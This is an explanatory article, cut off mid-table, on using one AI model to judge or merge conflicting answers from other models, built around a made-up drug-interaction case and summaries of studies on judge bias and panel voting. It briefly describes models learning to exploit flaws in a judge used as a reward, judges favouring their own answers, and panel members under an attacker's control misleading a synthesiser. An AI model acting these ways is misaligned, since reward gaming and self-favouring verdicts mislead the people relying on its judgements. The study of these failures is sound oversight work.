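# Using one AI model to judge or summarise disagreements between other models

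## What a model arbiter does and why people use one

A model arbiter is an AI language model that reads other models' answers and chooses between them, merges them, or reports on them. People mostly use one when they have asked several models the same question and got conflicting answers. An arbiter that gives a verdict is a judge, and one that combines several answers into a single answer or summary is a synthesiser. The models that answered the question are the panel.

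The running example is a made-up case. A person who takes one drug is about to start another and asks five models whether the two are safe together. Four answer yes. The fifth answers that the first drug makes the body clear the second more slowly, and cites a drug reference.

### Why people ask several models

A model can be confident in a wrong answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a medical assistant that confidently states the wrong drug interaction. The model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal such errors, because a confident model has low uncertainty whether its answer is right or wrong. Gorbett and Jana therefore had a second model read the first one's answer and measured how improbable the second model rated each word. When Llama-3-8B gave 1942 instead of 1941 as the year the United States entered the Second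 World War, Qwen2.5-7B rated "1942" as unlikely, which correctly signalled an error.

This signal scored 0.73 on average at telling wrong answers from right ones on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the first model's own uncertainty worked better on some trivia questions. The result is better evidence for the general idea than for any particular score with today's large models.

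An older argument for using an arbiter comes from machine learning, which has long combined imperfect predictors to get better accuracy than any one of them gives. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) applies this idea to models that draft security requirements. But the gain depends on the predictors making different mistakes. Language models share training data and defaults, so their errors are correlated, meaning they coincide more often than independent errors would.

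*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, while disagreement is strong evidence that something is worth checking. The project behind the paper used models to translate software, and the team tried a second model only for cost reasons. It disagreed with the usual model on a single unit of code, which led the team to its first translation that had passed as acceptable but was silently wrong. In the drug question, four votes for "safe" may all come from the same gap in the models' training data.

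### Why another model handles the disagreement

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models answered 100 research questions. The answers from one of them, Claude Opus 5, averaged 5,333 words. Comparing three such answers claim by claim would take a person a morning for each question.

One reason people turn to models is the amount of material to read. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAI-26, a large AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice the previous year's number. The organisers had to recruit over 28,000 people to review papers and oversee the process. An AI system then wrote an additional review of each of 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than a dollar a paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and nobody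 asked the system to arbitrate between reviewers.

Arbitration can be expensive, though. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that drafts machine-learning papers. In its multi-model mode, three models draft separately and criticise one another before a fourth combines the drafts. A run costs $50–200 in that mode and $10–40 in the basic version.

Some work, such as a long proof in an unfamiliar field, is too hard for a person to check, even with unlimited time. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. A model arbiter could help by comparing two proofs and pointing to the step where they diverge, which a person may be able to check even if they cannot check the rest.

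In debate, models argue against each other and a judge, who can be a person or another model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two shows how much the opposing argument helps the judge.

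### Four forms of output

The simplest output is a vote count, such as four for "safe" and one for "not safe". A count takes almost no work to produce, and it shows the person that one model dissented. But it leaves out the models' reasons, so the person can't tell whether the dissent rests on a drug reference or is a slip.

Even counting takes some judgement when the answers are free text. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that decides whether a panel has reached consensus. The model must count abbreviations and paraphrases of an answer as the same answer, but not answers that only partly overlap. If one of the four "safe" answers had been "safe with monitoring", a strict reading of that rule would leave three votes for "safe" and two separate dissents.

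A verdict such as "Do not combine these drugs" gives the person something to act on. In the system just mentioned, a moderator model picks the most likely answer when the panel disagrees, and its final output is only that answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A person who sees only this output would not learn if four out of five models had given the opposite answer, or why the moderator chose this one.

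Unlike a vote count, a judge can side with the minority. A judge that looked up the fifth model's reference could overrule the other four. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the judge's instructions even say it may choose a different answer when both models advising it agree. A judge could also overrule a correct majority for bad reasons, since judges have biases of their own.

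A merged answer is a single text that a synthesiser writes from all five answers. For the drug question, it might read: "These medicines are generally safe together, but tell your doctor about anything else you take." This reads well but omits the warning. Wu and colleagues measured similar losses. A fourth model organised three models' answers into notes, then wrote a final answer from the notes, and a separate judge scored every answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain. The merged answers covered 99.1% of the points that all three models had made, 85.7% of those that two had made, and 51.1% of those that only one had made.

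The 51.1% figure is not a survival rate for dissents, because a point that only one model makes is often an extra detail that no other model disputes. But the fifth model's warning would also be a point that only one model makes, which puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

A merged answer can also be better than every answer it draws on. On a question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, the merged answer combined one model's figures with another's method for working around missing official statistics. It scored 88.1, while the best single answer scored 81.7. On a question about insurance for journalists in the Balkans, merging had the opposite effect. Two of the three models had earned full marks for assessing whether the budget would suffice, but the merged answer repeatedly expressed uncertainty on that point and earned 1 out of 4.

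The remaining form is a disagreement report, which sets out who holds which position, on what grounds, and what remains unresolved. For the drug question:

> Four models answer that the drug combination is safe but cite no source. Another answers that the first drug slows clearance of the second and cites a drug reference, which no one has checked.

The person now knows exactly what to ask a pharmacist, but doesn't have the convenience of an answer. Someone who can't reach a pharmacist may be little better off than with the five original answers.

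Microsoft introduced a product of this type in March 2026. The company's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and another model summarises where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what each alone contributes. Microsoft keeps both reports beside the summary so that readers can check it. *The Star Chamber*, a tool from Mozilla.ai, sorts several models' comments on program code in much the same way.

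In practice the forms mix. The combining model that Abdelmoneum and colleagues describe writes one merged draft, but it must also address the disagreements and give its reason for choosing one alternative over another.

### A right verdict and a faithful report

It is easy to confuse whether an arbiter's verdict is right with whether its report accurately describes what the models wrote.

Suppose the drug interaction is real, but four of the five models wrote that the drugs do not interact. An arbiter writes, "The models agree that these drugs interact. Do not combine them." The verdict is right and the person is safe, but the arbiter has misreported what the models wrote. The person now believes the models agreed and does not know that most of them missed a dangerous interaction.

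Now suppose the arbiter writes, "Four models call the combination safe and one cites an interaction. On balance it is safe." It reports the models' answers accurately but reaches the wrong verdict. This person can still catch the error because the summary includes the dissent. A test that scores only final answers would fail this arbiter and pass the one that invented a consensus.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) illustrates the same split in a scheme for labelling a model's summary of a document. In one example, the document claims that 2+2=5, and the summary reads "A study confirmed that 2+2=4". The summary gets the arithmetic right but makes a false statement about the study. The scheme gives a different label to a summary that reports the claim unchanged and adds a clearly separate note that it may be wrong. An arbiter can likewise report what the models wrote and then give its own conclusion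 separately.

### Errors and ground truth

Scoring a verdict requires ground truth, which is the correct answer established by a source other than the models being tested. If "these drugs interact" counts as the positive finding, a judge can give a false positive by reporting an interaction that doesn't exist, or a false negative by missing one that does.

| | The drugs do interact | The drugs do not interact |
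|---|---|---|
| **Judge reports an interaction** | True positive | False positive: the patient gives up a safe treatment |
| **Judge reports no interaction** | False negative: the patient takes a harmful combination | True negative |

Two ratios summarise such a table. Precision is the share of positive findings that are correct, or true positives divided by all positives reported. Recall is the share of real positives that the judge found, or true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.

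Stricter standards usually produce fewer false positives but more false negatives. *Theoria* (2026) reports results for three automated methods of certifying answers to very hard exam questions, where a positive is a certificate that an answer is correct. When all three methods had to approve, 67 answers got through and 2 of them conflicted with the official key. When approval from any one was enough, 140 got through and 15 conflicted, so certificates roughly doubled while apparent errors rose more than sevenfold. The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a drug combination, a missed interaction may do far more harm than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

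The answer key itself can be doubtful. The paper's method certified nine answers that conflicted with the key. The researchers gave these to a panel of four model judges, and in one case no judge sided with the key.

Drug interactions have the same problem. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the ground-truth labels for 750 test cases from a standard drug reference, and three pharmacists independently reviewed every case. But they warn that other references may classify some interactions differently.

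Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, compared ChatGPT-5 with a commercial interaction checker on 101 intensive-care patients. The model flagged a median of 6 interactions per patient, and the checker flagged a median of 0. Of the model's 726 alerts, 349 were for drug combinations for which the checker listed no interaction. If the checker is ground truth, nearly half the alerts were false positives. But Ceylan and colleagues treat it only as a comparator, so some of the 349 may be real interactions. The fifth model's citation in the running example also needs checking, because a citation alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

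### Where arbiters work

Model arbiters are most visible in answer services such as Microsoft's, but much of their work is grading. Developers and researchers need scores for thousands of long answers, and they have increasingly let models assign them since a 2023 paper on model judges by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade its own product on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Wu and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to grade answers to the same tasks against 3,934 criteria. They had a second judge regrade 30 of the tasks, and on 8 of those, counting ties, the two judges disagreed about whether the notes-first method or a simpler one-step merge had done better.

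A judge's scores can also serve as training rewards. The developer adjusts a model to produce answers that the judge rates highly, so the model can learn to exploit flaws in the judge.

In academic peer review, the disagreeing parties are often people. A senior reviewer normally writes a meta-review that weighs the individual reports. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of models to write it. The reports usually conflict, with reviewers expressing both positive and negative opinions on clarity for 59.56% of papers and on how far the work advances the field for 64.52%. Wang and colleagues argue that a meta-review should not collapse such conflicts into a single summary, and their system gives weakly supported opinions less weight without discarding them. AAAI (2025) announced that its own review process would use language models to write an extra first-round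 review, which Biswas and colleagues later reported on, and to summarise where reviewers agreed and disagreed for the senior committee members who oversee them.

Arbiters also read agent logs. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and editing files, and its log can be thousands of lines long. The arbiter reports on the log to a person who will probably never open it. Often there is no competing answer to compare, so that person relies almost entirely on the report being accurate.

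## Choosing between a vote, a verdict and a merged answer

The choice depends mainly on whether the question has a right answer and on how often the models make the same mistakes. The number of model calls matters too. A vote among five models takes five calls, while some ways of merging their answers take about twice as many.

### Does the question have a right answer?

Whether two drugs interact is a question of fact, even when nobody at hand knows the answer. But the right choice for a patient weighing faster pain relief against a small risk of side effects depends partly on what that patient values. If five models vote on that choice, the result only shows which option most of them favour.

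AI judges tend to pick a side even on questions that have no consensus answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a "no-consensus" benchmark built from ten datasets. It covers seven kinds of disagreement, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Where human answers were on record, the benchmark generally included only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions directly and could call a question debatable. Each model then judged two short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie.

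In the paper's illustration, a model asked directly whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends answers that it depends on the person, but as a judge it picks a winner. On matters of taste, the share of neutral results was 72 to 96 percentage points lower when models compared two arguments than when they answered directly. On unsolved questions, such as whether parallel universes exist, it was 78 to 95 points lower. Scoring each argument separately from 0 to 10, and counting equal scores as neutral, reduced the drop on matters of taste to between 51 and 78 points.

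Part of the explanation is that the judges were answering a different question, namely which argument was better. Their instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and the transcripts suggest that they gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to which side an argument took. A judge may well be right that one argument is better than the other, but it is a mistake to read "B wins" as the answer to the original question. The models in this study are about two years old, and newer judges may declare more ties.

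Offering a neutral option helps, since GPT-4o usually picked a side in an early trial without one. But the benchmark's judges had that option and mostly didn't use it, so splitting the question is safer. In the drug case, a judge can decide whether the first drug slows clearance of the second, and a disagreement report can set out the arguments about whether the benefit justifies the risk. Other questions divide people only because context is missing. For example, whether drinking alcohol is legal depends on the country.

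### How much a majority is worth

Suppose five models each answer a two-option question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

If five models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all five are right 32.8% of the time (0.8⁵) and all five are wrong 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). A unanimous answer is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

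Now suppose that half the time all five models share one draw, so they are either all right (with 80% probability) or all wrong. In those cases a majority is no better than one model. Overall, the majority is now right 87% of the time. Unanimous answers are twice as common as before, but only 85% of them are right.

| Vote | How often, independent errors | How often right | How often, half shared | How often right |
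|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 99.9% | 66% | 85% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 98.5% | 21% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 80% | 13% | 80% |
| All votes | 100% | 94% | 100% | 87% |

Oddly, a 4–1 vote is more reliable than a unanimous one in this simple model, because a split can only happen when the five did not share a draw. Real models can share errors in smaller groups, as the four that answer "safe" may do, so 98.5% is not a sound estimate for the drug question.

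By a standard formula, n models whose errors have a correlation of ρ between each pair are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. In the made-up example, ρ is 0.5, so the five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that amounted to about two independent votes. The formula gives that panel an average correlation of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 in the example.

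### How independent models are in practice

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Models of similar accuracy gave different answers on 16–66% of the questions. Among the best models, with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16–38%. These differences can't be explained by prompt wording or random sampling, because all the models received the same prompts and none sampled its answers at random.

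But this is less disagreement than independent errors would usually produce. If two models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, exactly one of them is right on 42% of questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so they disagree at least that often. For two models with 80% accuracy, the minimum is 32%. Most of the range for the best models is below both figures. So a second opinion is often useful, but it usually counts for less than an independent vote.

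*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper covering more than 350 models, examines how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random wrong guesses on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. A panel made up of the strongest model from each developer may therefore share many of the same errors.

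Models' errors can also all point in the same direction. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore student essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The human graders' scores had given an effect size of 0.44, and the models' scores gave between 0.19 and 0.35. If the human figure is right, every model underestimated the effect, and averaging the eight estimates would not fix that. In another reanalysis, of Russian state television news, some models reproduced the original finding that the coverage tended to credit officials for good economic news, while others suggested that it tended to blame them for bad news. A person who had asked only one model would not have known how much the conclusion depended on which model they chose.

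Judges seem to have the same problem. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 16 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, could mark answers right or wrong when shown the correct answer. The best judge, Phi-4, was accurate 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues also formed every three-judge jury from the top five judges, and majority voting added only 0.06%. Three judges of that accuracy would reach about 97% if their errors were independent. But the top five all came from the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families, so every jury had at least two members from the same family. A jury drawn from more families might gain more.

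### A varied panel of paper reviewers

Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested a much more varied panel. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did, but the combined scores of eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Together, the models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

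Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more diverse models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine models acted as adjudicators, reading the reviews of a paper and deciding whether to accept it. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. After reading the AI reviews of one paper, all nine recommended accepting it, although the conference had rejected it. When they read the human reviews, a majority recommended rejecting it.

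Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the conference based its own decision on those human reviews. But the result does illustrate a problem that adding arbiters can't solve. If all nine read the same slanted evidence, they can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

Human reviews are also an imperfect standard. The main count of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings can be true, because each AI review may be better than a typical human one while eight of them are too similar to add much to each other.

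### Voting, and when to ask another judge

Counting votes takes little compute, the result is easy to check, and no single model determines it. Voting works best when the answers are short enough that matching ones can be counted. The split is also useful information, even if the majority is barely more accurate than one model.

*ReviewMap* (2026) had three leading models sort peer review comments into types and compared their answers with the most common choice of five people. The models were unanimous on 430 comments and matched the people's choice on 94.7% of them. On the 40 comments where the models split, the model panel's answer matched only 57.5% of the time, so a split is a good reason to look more closely.

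In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), two judges mark each answer true or false against a reference answer, and a third casts the deciding vote only if they disagree. This costs less than asking all three judges every time and gives the same true-or-false verdict, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Compared with a human majority, DAFE scored 0.91–0.99 on three sets of questions and 0.68–0.85 on a fourth, and it beat every individual judge in all 16 comparisons. These results come from old models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5), and the judges could see a correct answer, which a person with five conflicting answers about a drug usually doesn't have.

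DAFE does not recheck a judgement when the first two judges make the same mistake. The *ReviewMap* figures suggest that this matters. The panel differed from the human choice on 40 comments and was unanimous on 23 of them. A rule that rechecks only split votes would have missed more than half of those cases.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a broader rule. Three judges from different developers decided whether a review had caught an error that the researchers had planted in a scientific paper. If the judges disagreed or were unsure, they looked again with the full paper attached. This happened for 34.9% of the planted errors, mostly because of uncertainty, but reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts, a small change for so much extra work. Still, the second look adds evidence, whereas the extra judge in DAFE may have the same blind spot as the first two. Checking a random sample of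 unanimous verdicts by hand would show how often they are wrong.

### Merging answers through a council

A vote is little use when each answer is a long treatment plan and no two are the same. One option is a council, in which models review each other's answers before one of them writes a merged answer. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested this on 100 written cases of eye disease, using a procedure adapted from code by Andrej Karpathy:

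1. Four models answer the same case independently. Each gives a diagnosis, four alternative diagnoses and five next steps.
2. Each model sees all four answers without the models' names. It assesses their strengths and weaknesses, including those of its own answer, and ranks them from best to worst.
3. One of the four models acts as chair. It reads the case, the answers and the reviews, and writes a single final answer.

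Misaghi and colleagues ran three councils and compared each with the average of its four members working alone.

| Council | Correct diagnosis, council | Correct diagnosis, members | Harmful answers, council | Harmful answers, members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship commercial models | 95.0% | 90.8% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| Fast commercial models | 96.0% | 86.5% | 16.0% | 31.8% |
| Open-source models | 91.0% | 83.2% | 22.0% | 38.5% |

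These are large improvements, especially in safety. A model graded the answers against expert notes, and a second model judge confirmed the overall pattern, although the two agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful. Each case also had a single intended diagnosis, which made the cases simpler than those of real patients.

However, the table does not show that a council beats its best member, and at least one did not. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers about 9% of the time, 7 percentage points less often than the fast commercial council it belonged to. GPT-5.2 and the larger GPT-5.2 Pro also gave more complete treatment plans than their councils. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may dilute a strong model's answer. The study also did not compare councils with a plain vote on the diagnosis, so it's unclear how much the ranking and merging helped beyond having four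 models.

Of the councils' harmful answers, 60.4% were harmful only because of something they left out, compared with 44.5% for single models. This may be because the council drops findings that only one model mentions, such as the fifth model's warning in the drug example. But the councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall. Harmful omissions fell from about 14% of all answers for single models to about 10% for councils, and dangerous advice fell by even more.

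A council of four needs nine model calls: four answers, four reviews and the final merge. Misaghi and colleagues saw the largest safety gains with fast and open-source models, for which the extra calls are also cheapest. A council is harder to justify for someone who already uses one of the best models.

### When some members are persistently wrong

The panel members discussed so far have been roughly equally good. But a member can be wrong most of the time because it is out of date, has poor instructions or is under an attacker's control. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) compares ways of combining answers from a panel of three models when some members persistently argue for wrong answers.

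The accuracy of plain voting fell towards chance. Merging the answers didn't prevent errors, because the synthesiser read the misleading members' arguments and could be swayed by them. On one dataset, it was misled more often than the plain vote.

Stan and Napoletano instead weight each member's vote by its past reliability. The method uses only which answers a member supported or opposed, not how well it argued. In the simplest case, a member that is right with probability r gets a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)). A member with r = 0.6 gets 0.41, and one with r = 0.5 gets 0 because its vote carries no information. At r = 0.2 the weight is −1.39, so the member's support for an answer counts as evidence against it.

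Suppose two members with r = 0.2 call the drug combination safe, and one with r = 0.6 calls it unsafe. A plain vote gives "safe" by two to one. In a weighted vote, "safe" scores −2.77 and "unsafe" scores 0.41, so "unsafe" wins.

When the panel included misleading members, this method was the most accurate on two-option questions, but another trained method did best on one type of multiple-choice test. When all members were honest, this method beat plain voting by only 1.7 points, and a baseline that worked out the answer from scratch was more accurate than both.

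The weights also give a more realistic level of confidence. A plain vote treats a unanimous answer as certain, but unanimous panels in this study were wrong 18% of the time. If members about as reliable as these (0.74, 0.68 and 0.68) made independent errors, their unanimous answers to two-option questions would be wrong about 7% of the time.

Learning the weights takes about 25 questions with known answers. The method assumes that members keep behaving as they did on those questions, so it fails if a member is reliable at first and misleading later, or if the misleading behaviour moves from one member to another. Weights also can't fix slanted evidence that every member has read, because then the fault doesn't lie with any particular member.

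### When a single verdict is better

A single judge makes sense when one model is clearly better than the others, as GPT-5.2 was in the ophthalmology study. But usually nobody knows in advance which model that is. Misaghi and colleagues knew only because they had expert answers to grade against. Without a set of test questions, a council may be the safer choice because it protects the user against picking a weak model.

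A small test set only partly solves this. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of an estimate from 25 questions is about 8 percentage points. That many questions are enough to identify a model that is usually wrong, but too few to reliably distinguish an 80% model from an 85% one.

The better reason to use a judge is that it can check evidence. Suppose four models agree and a fifth disagrees, citing a drug reference. If the judge checks the reference and it supports the fifth model, the other four votes should count for very little. A judge without access to the reference is choosing between the same unsupported claims as the person who asked, so a report of the disagreement is more useful than a verdict.

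## Choosing a judge model and testing it

Models that write the best answers are not always the best at judging them. A judge may give different verdicts on different runs, be influenced by the order or length of the answers, approve wrong answers, or favour its own. The size of these errors varies widely between models, and none of them can be detected from a single verdict.

### Verdicts that change between runs

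Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a judge can pick different winners when given the same two answers twice. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the judge's most common one. A judge that picks answer A in 40 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 20%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the pairs had a flip rate above 20%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so an ordinary mix of questions would probably give lower figures. The answers were also shown in random order, so some of the flips may be order effects.

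Repeating the judgement and taking the majority makes the verdict more consistent. If a judge picks A in 70% of runs, a majority of 5 runs gives A 84% of the time, and a majority of 11 gives A 92%. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But a 6–5 split may be better read as a tie. When the same judges scored the two answers separately, the average gap was less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet they often still picked a winner.

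Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not guarantee reproducible verdicts, though many developers assume it does. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this assumption with ten runs of four judges, each fixed to one version. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. A likely cause is that cloud servers process requests in batches, which changes tiny rounding errors in the calculation, though Ayyagari did not test this.

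These flips barely affected Gemini's ranking of ten models, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of questions. They can't cancel out for a person asking a single question about two drugs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), leading models sometimes chose different winners when asked 20 times who should win the same case, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it.

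### Order and length effects

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. The standard test swaps the answers and checks whether the verdict changes, but an unstable judge will sometimes change its verdict even when the order stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore also sent each prompt twice with the answers in their original order. If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts after a swap and 4% on a repeat, the order effect is 5 percentage points.

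By this measure, the order effect was 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 points for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was up to 24 points for typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

A very high reversal rate is enough to show an order effect, even without rerunning the judge with the answers in the same order. If a judge ignores order and picks answer A with probability p each time, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four older open-weight families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped, which random flips of this kind can't explain.

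The usual way to cancel the effect of answer order is to have the judge compare every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

Bias towards longer answers is harder to test for, because a longer answer may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising doctors. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after adjusting for which model wrote them and their position in the list. Some of that gain may come from useful detail.

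Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by padding answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges marked them down, and all five sometimes switched away from the better answer when it was padded. Recent judges may therefore favour extra detail but penalise filler. A test should pad the better answer as well as the worse one, because if only the worse answer is padded, a judge that only penalises padding will look accurate.

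Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer also changed the 2026 judges' verdicts. A judge may be right to penalise an invented citation. But in the drug question, the fifth model's warning depends on a citation, and a judge that can't look it up might penalise that answer too.

### Approval of wrong answers

A judge that approves almost everything looks accurate when most answers are right. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged that feedback. They accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

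Suppose a judge with these error rates reads 100 answers, of which 70 are right. It approves about 67 of the right answers (96% of 70) and about 22 of the wrong ones (75% of 30). About 75% of the roughly 90 answers it approves are therefore right, compared with 70% of all the answers, so its approval is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

A rejection is more informative. The judge rejects about 10 answers, and 7 or 8 of them are wrong, so a rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 30% to 73%.

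Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the wrong feedback than any other judge in the study, but it also accepted less of the correct feedback than any other. The table compares it with the typical judge, again assuming that 70% of answers are right.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 96% | 83.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 25% | 53.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |
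| Approved answers that are right | 75% | 81% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 73% | 59% |

The two judges have the same overall accuracy but suit different uses. If the main danger is an answer that wrongly calls a drug combination safe, Gemini is the better choice because it accepts 14 wrong answers, compared with the other judge's 22.

Majority voting did not fix the leniency, because most of the judges were lenient. The largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected reduced that error to 2.8%. This rule estimates a model's overall quality well, but individual verdicts may be less reliable, because wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections can cancel out in the overall estimate. A different panel would probably need a different threshold.

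A judge may be lenient partly because it would have made the same mistake itself. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for such correlated errors in 18 models from six families. Their audit compares how often two models fail the same question with how often they would do so by chance, given its difficulty. For example, two models that each fail 10% of easy questions would both fail 1% of them by chance. If they both fail 4%, the excess is 3 percentage points. The audit gives more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. A second measure checks whether two models pick the same wrong option more often than that option's general popularity would explain.

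Models whose errors overlapped more tended to judge each other's wrong answers more leniently, with a correlation of about 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.45 on another. Giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a plain majority vote.

However, the audit measures a question's difficulty by how many other models fail it. If nearly all models answer a question about two drugs wrongly because they lack the same fact, the audit rates the question as hard and gives their shared error little weight.

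### Favouritism towards a model's own answers

The best model should often pick its own answer when it acts as judge, so counting how often a judge does this doesn't measure self-preference. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin.

Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fifth on average, the gap is three positions. Quality alone doesn't produce a gap, because the other judges would also rank a good answer highly.

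On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight did so, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges ranked them 0.73 positions lower still.

The 1.22 figure slightly overstates how far a judge promotes its own answer, because the other judges push that answer down when they promote their own. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would promote its own answer by about 1.07 positions.

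Hiding the authors' names does not solve the problem, because the gap appeared in the main test, where the names were already hidden. Revealing them on 200 of the questions reduced the gap by 0.09 positions.

The method also can't distinguish favouritism from a correct minority view. If the fifth model in the drug example were the judge, it would probably rank its own warning first, while the other four might rank it last. The method would count this as self-preference even if the warning were right. Comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements would help, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed that check when they published.

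Judges also favour answers from models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from every pair of these families. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the support each family's answers received, where 50% means they won as often as they lost.

| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other three judges | Difference, from unrounded figures |
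|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
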